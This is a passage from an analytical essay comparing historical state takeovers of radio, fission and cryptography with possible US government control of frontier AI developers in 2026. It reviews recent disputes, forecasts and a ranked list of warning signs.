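RCA's articles allowed only US citizens as directors or officers and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. At the board's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard to present the government's views at its meetings. These arrangements did not give the Navy a veto. Daniels had declined to sign an agreement promising naval support for the new company, which went ahead without it. Howeth dates the decline of the Navy's power over radio policy from that moment. By 1920 the state no longer had command of radio, but it had influence over a private near-monopoly.

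### Cryptography, 1976–2000

In cryptography, government agencies started with most of the expertise, and outsiders caught up. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people could agree on a secret key even over a tapped line. British government mathematicians had found closely related methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997.

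In July 1977 a National Security Agency employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect students than a professor, so Martin Hellman, a professor there, presented two students' papers on their behalf at a conference that October.

In spring 1978, the Patent Office imposed formal secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. The inventors all protested publicly, and officials lifted both orders within the year. In 1980, the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, that the National Security Agency wanted to fund part of his research instead. Adleman objected publicly because he worried about what the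 agency might do if it disliked the results.

The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement. In February 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The proposal closely resembled Breit's scheme of 1940. But Breit's reviewers were fellow scientists and France was falling, whereas academics in 1981 saw no comparable danger, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

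By 1993 ordinary businesses wanted encryption, and the government was trying to preserve its access to encrypted communications. In April the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Use of the chip was voluntary, but companies and civil liberties groups attacked the plan. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep the encryption while defeating the investigators' access. Few customers outside the government wanted the chip, especially abroad.

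Export control was the only one of these tools that transferred decision-making power to the government for long. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies often sold weaker versions to foreigners, and the government had partial control over release for more than twenty years. The controls cost American companies sales while foreign competitors offered strong products. They also failed to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. A free program called PGP spread over the internet after 1991, and in 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, because the controls didn't cover printed matter. Meanwhile, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won court rulings that source code was protected speech, although an appeals court later withdrew one of them to rehear the case.

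In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's milder controls. New rules in January 2000 let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a technical review.

The early signs did not lead to lasting state control over encryption because researchers could avoid almost every restriction. Inventors could avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents, and professors could decline the agency's money or ignore its advice. Congress could have closed these gaps by requiring permission to publish or use encryption, but it never did, and by the 1990s banks and software companies would have fought such a law. The agency kept some influence by less visible means. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that it had worked to weaken commercial encryption.

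### The dates side by side

| Sign | Fission | Radio | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Failed pact in spring 1939; effective by summer 1940 | Censors in private stations, August 1914 | Two orders in spring 1978, lifted within the year |
| State funding | February 1940 | Naval purchases of equipment, before 1914 | Civilian research grants, 1970s |
| Staff clearance | June 1940 | None; citizenship rule at RCA, October 1919 | None for academics |
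| Allocation of materials | July 1942 | None | None |
| Military command | September 1942; complete in May 1943 | April 1917 | None |
| Legal ownership | August 1946 | Coastal stations, by December 1918 | None |
| Relaxation | August 1964 | March 1920 | November 1996 to January 2000 |

In both takeovers, the state took command before it made its main claim to ownership, about four years earlier for fission and more than a year earlier for many radio stations. Anyone who waited for nationalization would have noticed both takeovers too late.

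The table leaves out the laws that made the takeovers easy. Wilson's order used a power that Congress had granted almost five years earlier, in a 1912 law that explicitly provided for a wartime takeover of radio. The priority system behind the Manhattan District's ratings began with an act of 28 June 1940, when the government had spent only a few thousand dollars on uranium research. That act, however, concerned military orders in general, so an observer who followed only bills about uranium would have missed it.

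### What made control possible

War did more than any other condition to pass control to the state. It brought the 1912 radio law into force and made people willing to accept controls they would otherwise have fought. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley physics laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that six months earlier "I should have been opposed to any such procedure". The state gave up control of radio within sixteen months of peace but kept control of fission, so a transfer that starts in war can outlast it. In 2026 an American court cited an active military conflict when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, but the government had not mobilised AI companies as it mobilised radio in 1917 or physics in 1942.

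A single buyer can dictate terms, and only governments wanted atomic bombs. The Navy was radio's biggest American customer, but shipping lines and newspapers also paid to send messages, and by the 1990s cryptography had customers everywhere. Frontier AI is further from having a single buyer than radio was. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the $17 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. Losing the contract alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic, which helps explain why the government's wider measures mattered so much more.

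Scarce materials gave the state its strongest control over fission. The Manhattan Project needed uranium ore, as well as steel and copper that other war programmes also needed, and it substituted silver for some of the copper. In radio, spectrum was scarce, and Daniels argued for a monopoly partly because stations interfered with one another. Cryptography needed only an ordinary computer. AI is much closer to fission in this respect, since frontier training depends on chips that nearly all come from one manufacturer. Unlike the Manhattan Project's plants, however, the data centres already exist and private companies run them. A thief can also copy a model's weights once training ends, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

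Secrecy is easier to arrange when a field has few experts, but these cases show that a small field isn't enough. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and Szilard still failed to keep the results secret. There were also few academic cryptographers in 1977, but the state could not keep their work secret. Szilard's plan needed the consent of people outside American control. A similar plan for AI would too, because some of the few companies that can train a frontier model are Chinese. These companies publish their weights, and their best models are only months behind the American ones.

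After war, the lack of a commercial market was probably the most important condition for state control. In 1946 no industry was selling fissionable material, so hardly anyone stood to lose when Congress made it state property. Marconi had a business to defend in 1919, and the software industry had a far larger one in the 1990s. Frontier AI developers have hundreds of millions of users, so a takeover like the one in 1946 would be expensive and unpopular.

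Having a market can also make a company easier to influence, because the company has more to lose. General Electric gave up a large sale partly to stay on good terms with the government, and Anthropic made promises about future models to get its current ones back on sale. Companies with customers may therefore stay privately owned and mostly independent while conceding particular decisions. This is why radio after the war seems the closest of the three precedents to AI in 2026. RCA stayed in private hands but accepted limits on foreigners and let a naval officer attend its board meetings. A major war would make the fission case more relevant.

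### Why three cases give no frequency

The state took control in one or two of the three cases, depending on whether radio is judged in 1918, when it counts as a transfer, or in 1921, when it counts as a failed one. Cryptography is also ambiguous, because the government controlled exports for decades.

Three cases are too few for a useful estimate of how often control passes to the state, even if it were clear which ones counted as transfers. If the three had been drawn at random and two were transfers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 99%. With one transfer, it would run from about 1% to 91%.

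The cases in this section are famous because the government fought over them and the fights left good records, so they are not a random sample. Suppose the armed forces took an interest in 40 new technologies during the twentieth century and the state took control of only two. A historian who studied those two and one well-known case where the state failed to take control would find a rate of 67%, when the true rate was 5%. A better estimate would require listing the technologies before looking at what happened to them, and including the dull ones that officials studied and then left alone.

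Some form of secrecy came early in all three cases, but cryptography is the only one in which the state's attempt at control failed from start to finish, and one failure is too few to estimate how often such signs are false alarms. The cases also aren't fully independent. All three are American, and the people in the later ones knew about the earlier ones. The physicists' self-censorship of 1940 was an obvious precedent for anyone proposing voluntary review in 1981. The cases can suggest mechanisms to look for, such as a law already in force or a foreign group that refuses to keep its findings secret, but the base rate has to come from other evidence.

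## Which signs come first and which come last

With both fission and radio, secrecy came early, military command later and legal ownership last. If control over AI also shifted in a regular order, observers would know which signs leave time to respond and which appear only after the shift has happened.

### The argument for a regular order

The argument has four premises:

- A government can't make sensible decisions about models it knows nothing about, so it first seeks sight of them through reports and tests.
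- Some of what officials see alarms them, so they seek a veto on release.
- Government agencies come to depend on the models. A supplier that can refuse or withdraw service is then a threat to them, so they seek assured use.
- Each step costs more than the one before in money, lawsuits and lost staff. A government therefore moves on only when the cheaper step has failed, and it takes ownership last or never.

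The premise about sight is reasonable for release, since an official needs some reason to stop a model, but it is weak for use. An army can buy a model, like it and want better terms without any testing programme. The argument also relies on the government being one actor that learns step by step, but the officials who fear a release and the officers who want to use the model work in different agencies and needn't wait for each other. The premise about cost is the most convincing, but costs depend on circumstances. For example, a government can become an owner cheaply if a company offers it shares.

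### Predictions from 2024 to 2026

The Cairo Review set out the fullest version of this order in June 2026, in three stages:

- Visibility: developers report incidents and large computing clusters, and officials evaluate models.
- Conditional permission: officials gate some deployments, restrict the release of weights and have a say over dangerous hacking and biological abilities.
- Operational integration: developers do classified work in secure facilities, and the government directs some computing capacity.

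According to the essay, seizing a company would become a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis. It lists four triggers that could push Washington towards integration or beyond: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Part of the sequence had already happened when the essay was published, since it discusses the withdrawal of Fable 5.

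In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. He expected a government project to build AI of general human ability by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He thought the result would look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he didn't rule out literal nationalization. His account has almost no intermediate stages, because he expected officials to treat AI as they treated Covid in early 2020, ignoring it for too long and then acting all at once.

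Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain. It appeared in April 2025 and gives dates for each step:

- Late 2026: the Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain.
- February 2027: the president decides against nationalization but adds security terms to the contract. China then steals a model, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team.
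- May 2027: the contract requires clearances within two months for everyone who works on the models.
- August 2027: officials draw up a plan to take rivals' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain.
- October 2027: government employees join a committee that manages the company.

The government gets nearly all of this through a defence contract and never vetoes a release. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the story's pace was plausible but faster than their median estimates, which ranged from 2028 to 2035 for the arrival of AI with general human ability. Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that the sequel, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation and not a prediction, so it can't be tested against events in the same way.

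In 2026 jhallard sketched a sequence that also starts with a military contract. The government demands that a developer remove limits from a model the government already uses, then demands the newest model, then a retrained version that refuses less. The dispute weakens the company until it needs a bailout, which gives the government board seats. jhallard also describes "nationalization by patience", in which the government waits for a laboratory to automate its research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would fall apart under pressure, but one with 15 executives and automated research would be as easy to manage as a defence contractor. An observer would see few early signs of this route, because the change happens inside the company.

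All these predictions put ownership last or leave it out. They differ on whether official testing, a military contract or a sudden scare comes first.

### The American record against the predictions

| Date | Event | Power the government sought | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Duty to report large training runs | Sight | Trump ended it in January 2025 |
| From 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies use Claude | Use, as a customer | Dispute over terms |
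| August 2025 | Deal for up to 9.9% of Intel | Ownership, but of a chipmaker | Stake with few free votes |
| 9 January 2026 | Pentagon orders "any lawful use" clauses | Use on its own terms | OpenAI accepted similar terms in February |
| 27 February 2026 | Government bans Anthropic after its refusal | Use, by coercion | Two courts disagree |
| 5 May 2026 | Three more developers agree to testing | Sight | Voluntary |
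| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Sight | Framework complete on 3 August but secret |
| 5 June 2026 | Memorandum 11 | Assured use | Effect on contracts mostly unknown |
| 12 June 2026 | Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Veto | Lifted after 18 days, but can return |
| June and July 2026 | Talks about shares in AI developers | Ownership | No known agreement |

The Pentagon tried to dictate terms of use almost seven months before the White House finished its framework for testing new models. The veto also came 52 days before that framework, although in theory officials examine models before blocking them. The reporting duty, the government's best legal source of information, had been gone for a year when the Pentagon made its demands, but the Pentagon didn't need that information to know that it wanted Claude.

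The government first gained sight in 2023, use in February 2026 (from OpenAI) and a veto in June 2026. The predicted order was sight, veto, use. This is poor evidence for the theory, because a random order would come at least this close half the time. Of the six possible orders of three events, three either match the prediction or differ from it only by swapping two adjacent events.

The premise that governments try cheap tools first also does badly. According to BISI's *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, officials had previously kept the supply-chain-risk label for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, yet the Pentagon used it against an American supplier within days of a failed negotiation. Nor does this administration treat ownership as a last resort. Besides its Intel shares, it held stakes in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and the lithium producer Lithium Americas, according to The Motley Fool's *Will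 Trump Nationalize SpaceX?*

The regular order fits much better if we separate civilian from military power. The military went from customer to operator to setter of terms, and then, in Memorandum 11, claimed command over changes. That order is partly unavoidable, because an army can't dictate terms for a product it has no interest in using. The civilian side went from reporting to testing to a veto, but the veto came before the rules for testing were ready.

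AI 2027 was roughly right that military contracts would come early, but it predicted quiet growth in late 2026 and did not include a public fight over what the model could do. The clearances and joint committee it predicted have not yet appeared, and neither has the project Aschenbrenner predicted. He also predicted a sombre mood in Washington but gave no threshold for it, so people will disagree about whether it has arrived. The Cairo Review expected the Fable 5 dispute to strengthen the case for mandatory reporting and clearer legal authority. By December the government had neither, although the secret framework may have reduced its need for them.

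### Why ownership came last in the earlier cases

Fission and radio support the claim that state ownership comes late, but not the explanation that governments take ownership when milder control fails. In both cases the armed forces were already in command when the state claimed ownership, and officials wanted to keep in peacetime what they had gained in war. Successful temporary control can therefore be a warning that ownership may follow.

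In cryptography, by contrast, the state restricted exports for more than twenty years, which gave it a partial veto on release, but it never went on to take command or ownership. A government can stop at any stage, so reaching one stage is only weak evidence that it will reach the next.

### A crisis can skip steps

Aschenbrenner's Covid comparison is the best objection to any fixed order of signs. Within a few weeks in 2020, the United States went from official complacency to a shutdown and emergency spending of more than 10% of national output, so an observer waiting for intermediate steps would have missed the change.

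Some steps are much easier to skip than others. A government in a hurry might let uncleared staff keep working, so a clearance requirement might never appear before the transfer. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the government's expedited routes for hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months, and that the clearance system isn't suited to bringing in many people during a crisis. AI 2027 assumes officials could clear most of a company's staff within about two months, which looks optimistic.

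A government can also act without hearings, published tests or a finished framework, as the June letter showed. But it can't easily act without a legal power to cite, or run the model itself without the weights, the hardware and people who understand them. In 1917 President Wilson could take over radio on the day the US entered the war because a 1912 law already allowed it. So before a crisis, it is more useful to watch standing legal powers and government data centres than to look for the next step in a sequence.

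A sign is also weaker evidence when some transfers skip the step it marks. For example, a sign that appears before 60% of transfers and in 5% of other cases raises a 10% probability of transfer to 57%. If half of all transfers happen in crises that skip the step, the sign appears before only 30% of transfers, and seeing it raises the probability to 40%. Not seeing it lowers the probability to about 8% instead of 4%, so its absence is much less reassuring.

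### Five signs in one month

Five apparent signs came within 25 days in June 2026: the executive order, Memorandum 11, Trump's confirmation of the talks about shares, the export letter, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and they were independent, together they would raise a 10% probability to 78%.

These events weren't independent. The order and the memorandum came from the same White House three days apart, and the export letter and the request to OpenAI both concerned the risks of releasing new models. The share talks had a separate origin, since Altman had proposed the idea in early 2025. Counting three groups instead of five separate events lowers the probability from 78% to 47%. The Cairo Review attributes Washington's move towards oversight to alarm about Mythos. If that alarm was behind everything except the share talks,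 there are only two groups and the probability is 31%. The ratio of 2 is invented, but the gap between 78% and 31% comes entirely from how an observer groups the events.

When several signs come from a single push, their sequence can also be accidental. According to the Cairo Review, the government pulled back an earlier version of the executive order in late May. The timing of the final version therefore depended partly on an argument over drafting, so which document came out first that week doesn't support a theory of state power.

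### What forecasters expect

Forecasts are another way to check the order, because forecasters can give separate probabilities to early and late steps. The most careful forecast comes from a 2025 workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, described in IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*. Participants were asked to assume that an AI system that makes AI research ten times faster first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a project led by the US government builds and acquires it.

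The definition was strict. The government had to decide whether and when to start or stop development, and also had to get the final model to deploy as it liked. In other words, it needed the decision to train and the decision on use, at least for its own copy. The average answer was 34%, which divides as follows:

| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
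| Government laboratory from the start | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

Nationalization accounts for only about an eighth of the total. Three participants thought the government would more likely acquire a system after a company had built it, which would let the government use the system but give it no say over training. Participants were very uncertain, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also gave them a list of 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI breakthroughs, so the estimate depends heavily on which past innovations one thinks AI resembles. Estimates from eleven people are a modest basis for a prior, but the question was at least clear.

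Public forecasts vary more in the events they cover. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which also covers AI projects, opened on 11 June 2025 with a deadline of 2029. The forecast was 20% late that year, with 82 forecasters, and 23% in mid-2026. In spring 2026, Octagon AI reported a price of 40% on the betting exchange Kalshi for the government taking operational control of any private AI company or project before 1 January 2030. Only 419 contracts had been traded, so a few people could have moved that price.

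Another Metaculus question asked whether the government would require clearances for the people leading research on the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed it at 36% when the question about taking control was at 20%. Forecasters thought a clearance rule was more likely than a takeover, even with a year less for it to happen. This is consistent with clearances coming before government control, but also with clearances being required and no takeover following.

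The definition matters even more on the play-money site Manifold. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which had few traders, gave 78% for "soft" and 47% for "hard" nationalization of at least one frontier company by 1 January 2030. A company counts as softly nationalized if the government gains powers in two of three areas: management, operations and finance. A requirement to exceed normal cybersecurity standards would be enough for operations, and a profit-sharing rule would be enough for finance, so a company subject to both would count even if it still made all five decisions about its models. Another Manifold question about nationalization excluded relationships like those of military contractors, so its answer could be no even if Aschenbrenner is right about his project.

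The Pentagon dispute hardly moved the market where it should have mattered most, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, which runs to 2030. The probability was 22% in September 2024, long before the dispute, and 23% in April 2026. Perhaps traders thought, sensibly, that excluding a supplier is not a step towards managing it. The market was also very small, so perhaps nobody was paying attention. Manifold's equivalent market on OpenAI jumped by 15 percentage points when Aschenbrenner published his essays, though no government had done anything.

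### Civilian agencies and the armed forces

If the government did lead a project, participants in the IAPS workshop put the probability of military or intelligence control at 46% and of civilian control at 54%. Those who leaned towards the military pointed out that national security would be the main reason for the project and that the Pentagon has a large budget. Those who leaned towards civilian control mentioned the Energy Department's supercomputers and the disadvantage of losing foreign researchers. The two probabilities are close, so a transfer to the state wouldn't necessarily mean a transfer to the armed forces.

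A transfer of power to civilian authorities would probably look different from a transfer to the armed forces. The civilian transfer starts with reporting, followed by testing, a veto and perhaps the rationing of chips. Each step needs a rule, letter or order, so outsiders often learn of it within days. The military transfer starts with a purchase, followed by a sealed network, new terms of use and command over changes. Classified research and clearances may come at any point after the purchase. Most of these military steps are clauses in contracts, and the more important ones are harder to see.

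More government control over public access to AI doesn't imply more military rights to use it, or the reverse. The export letter stopped the public from using Fable 5 but gave the Pentagon no new right to use it, while the Pentagon's new terms gave the department no say over public releases.

Power can also move from a civilian body to a security agency without developers losing any more of their own. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI, warned about this shift away from civilian standards bodies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reported his warning alongside a Pentagon budget request of $58.5 billion for AI and military command systems. An agency that both judges models and buys them may find it hard to keep the two roles separate. The argument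 is sound, although OpenAI has an interest in it.

Some of the movement is toward civilian agencies. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a new role for the Treasury, a civilian department. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Pentagon choose outside assessors for the classified tests, while a civilian standards institute published the criteria for trusted partners. If officials adopted it, the two would share power over releases. The sign to watch for is a rule that gives an agency in the military chain of command the final say over a civilian release.

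### The signs ranked

In the table below, the "weakest test" column shows which of the five tests each sign does worst on. Confidence is high where the placing follows from the sign's definition, medium where at least one dated case supports it, and low where it rests on reasoning alone.

| Sign and threshold | Decision right | Place | Main false alarm | Weakest test | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
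| Written order to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract | Use | Leading | Suppliers keep limits they can enforce | Likelihood ratio | Medium |
| Written right to reimpose a lapsed control | Release | Leading | Routine legal caution | Likelihood ratio | Low |
| A developer loses something for refusing a test | Release | Leading | An unrelated dispute | Visibility | Low |
| Bill saying developers "may not grant access" without an agency's finding | Train | Leading | The bill dies | Likelihood ratio | Low |
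| Presidential finding that AI chips are scarce and critical | Train, release | Leading | Officials only want their own orders filled | Lead time | Low |
| Subsidy terms that let officials choose an automated factory's output | None directly; power over production | Leading | The factory still needs thousands of workers | Visibility | Low |
| Legal duty to report training runs | Disclose, to the state | Coincident | The reports are voluntary | Reversibility | High |
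| Order or licence rule that stops a release | Release | Coincident | The company chose to wait | Lead time | High |
| Signed "any lawful use" clause with no limit the supplier can enforce | Use | Coincident | The model still refuses some tasks | Visibility | High |
| Clause against altering or withdrawing a model without official consent | Change or withdraw | Coincident | An ordinary service guarantee | Visibility | High |
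| Publication clause that covers research the state didn't fund | Disclose | Coincident | The clause covers only contract results | Visibility | High |
| Required clearance for all frontier research | Train | Coincident | Only secret contracts need clearances | Lead time | High |
| Order that takes chips from a training run | Train | Coincident | The order uses idle chips | Visibility | High |
| Share or contract with a veto over training or release | Train or release | Coincident | The veto covers only the headquarters | Lead time | High |
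| Several developers stop publishing on one military topic in the same quarter | Disclose | Lagging | Commercial or safety caution | Likelihood ratio | Medium |
| Several developers advertise ordinary research jobs for citizens only | Train | Lagging | New secret contracts | Likelihood ratio | Low |
| State buys a majority of a developer's votes | All five | Lagging | A rescue that ends with a sale | Lead time | Medium |

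Confidence is lowest for the signs that would provide the most valuable warning. Only the Pentagon's order on contract terms is supported by a dated American case, in which the order came 46 days before the ultimatum to Anthropic.

Other signs are uninformative on their own, because they appear about as often when no transfer of power is coming as when one is. Confidence in these placements is medium, because each sign has appeared at least once without the state taking over the decision that seemed at risk.

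| Sign | Ordinary explanation and main false alarm | Threshold at which it would become useful |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | Officials want to know what is coming | A developer can't release without it |
| Large defence contract | The army needs software | The army sets the terms for every supplier |
| Company engineers inside an agency | Technical support | The agency directs their work and approves changes |
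| Developer hires former spies | Protection against theft | An agency can reject the developer's staff |
| Passive minority stake | Investment or politics | Officials gain vetoes or vote against management |
| Defense Production Act invoked | Oil, munitions or power lines | The order or finding concerns AI chips |
| Total secrecy orders or robot installations | Ordinary military patents or factory investment | Orders on private AI inventors, or state control of output |
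| Public call for nationalization | Advocacy | A bill with sponsors from both parties |

Calls for nationalization deserve particular caution because they attract attention and anyone can make them. Schneier and Sanders published theirs in August 2026. In November, Ackerman wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that readers had mistaken an earlier column for a plea to bail the companies out. None of these writers could order a nationalization. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, is slightly better evidence because legislators can act on it. The Cairo Review reads it as early contingency planning.

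### China and other countries

In China, the state already steers private laboratories, so several events in the ranking happen whether or not it is about to take more power. If developers must always register their models, for example, registration has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of a further transfer. Some coincident signs also stop indicating a transfer, because a rule that lets officials block a release confirms a power they already had.

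The Cairo Review thinks Beijing would consider harder measures under five conditions:

- An indispensable laboratory resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's.
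- Leading laboratories use foreign capital or overseas computing clusters in ways the state won't accept.

Even then, it predicts tighter licensing, more party involvement inside companies and compulsory state access before any formal seizure. Beijing also has a reason not to seize its best laboratories, which need skilled engineers, paying customers and room to experiment. A nationalized laboratory could lose its researchers and fall behind even with plenty of state compute.

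Useful signs in China would therefore be changes in how forcefully the state uses its powers. AI 2027 describes an extreme case, in which nationalization starts in mid-2026 and the state eventually gathers the best researchers at one site and sends more than 80% of new chips there. If the state forced rival companies to merge, or banned companies that now routinely publish their model weights from doing so, that would be much stronger evidence than another registration rule.

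Military signs might be more informative than civilian ones in China. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in military work, whereas American models already run on the Pentagon's networks. A Chinese developer's first large military contract would therefore be a real change, although outsiders might not hear of it.

Most other countries have no frontier developer in their jurisdiction. Their governments can keep a foreign model off the domestic market or negotiate terms for their own use, but they can't take over the decision to train it. For them, the more urgent sign may be a transfer of power from developers to the US government, as foreign users of Fable 5 found out on 12 June.
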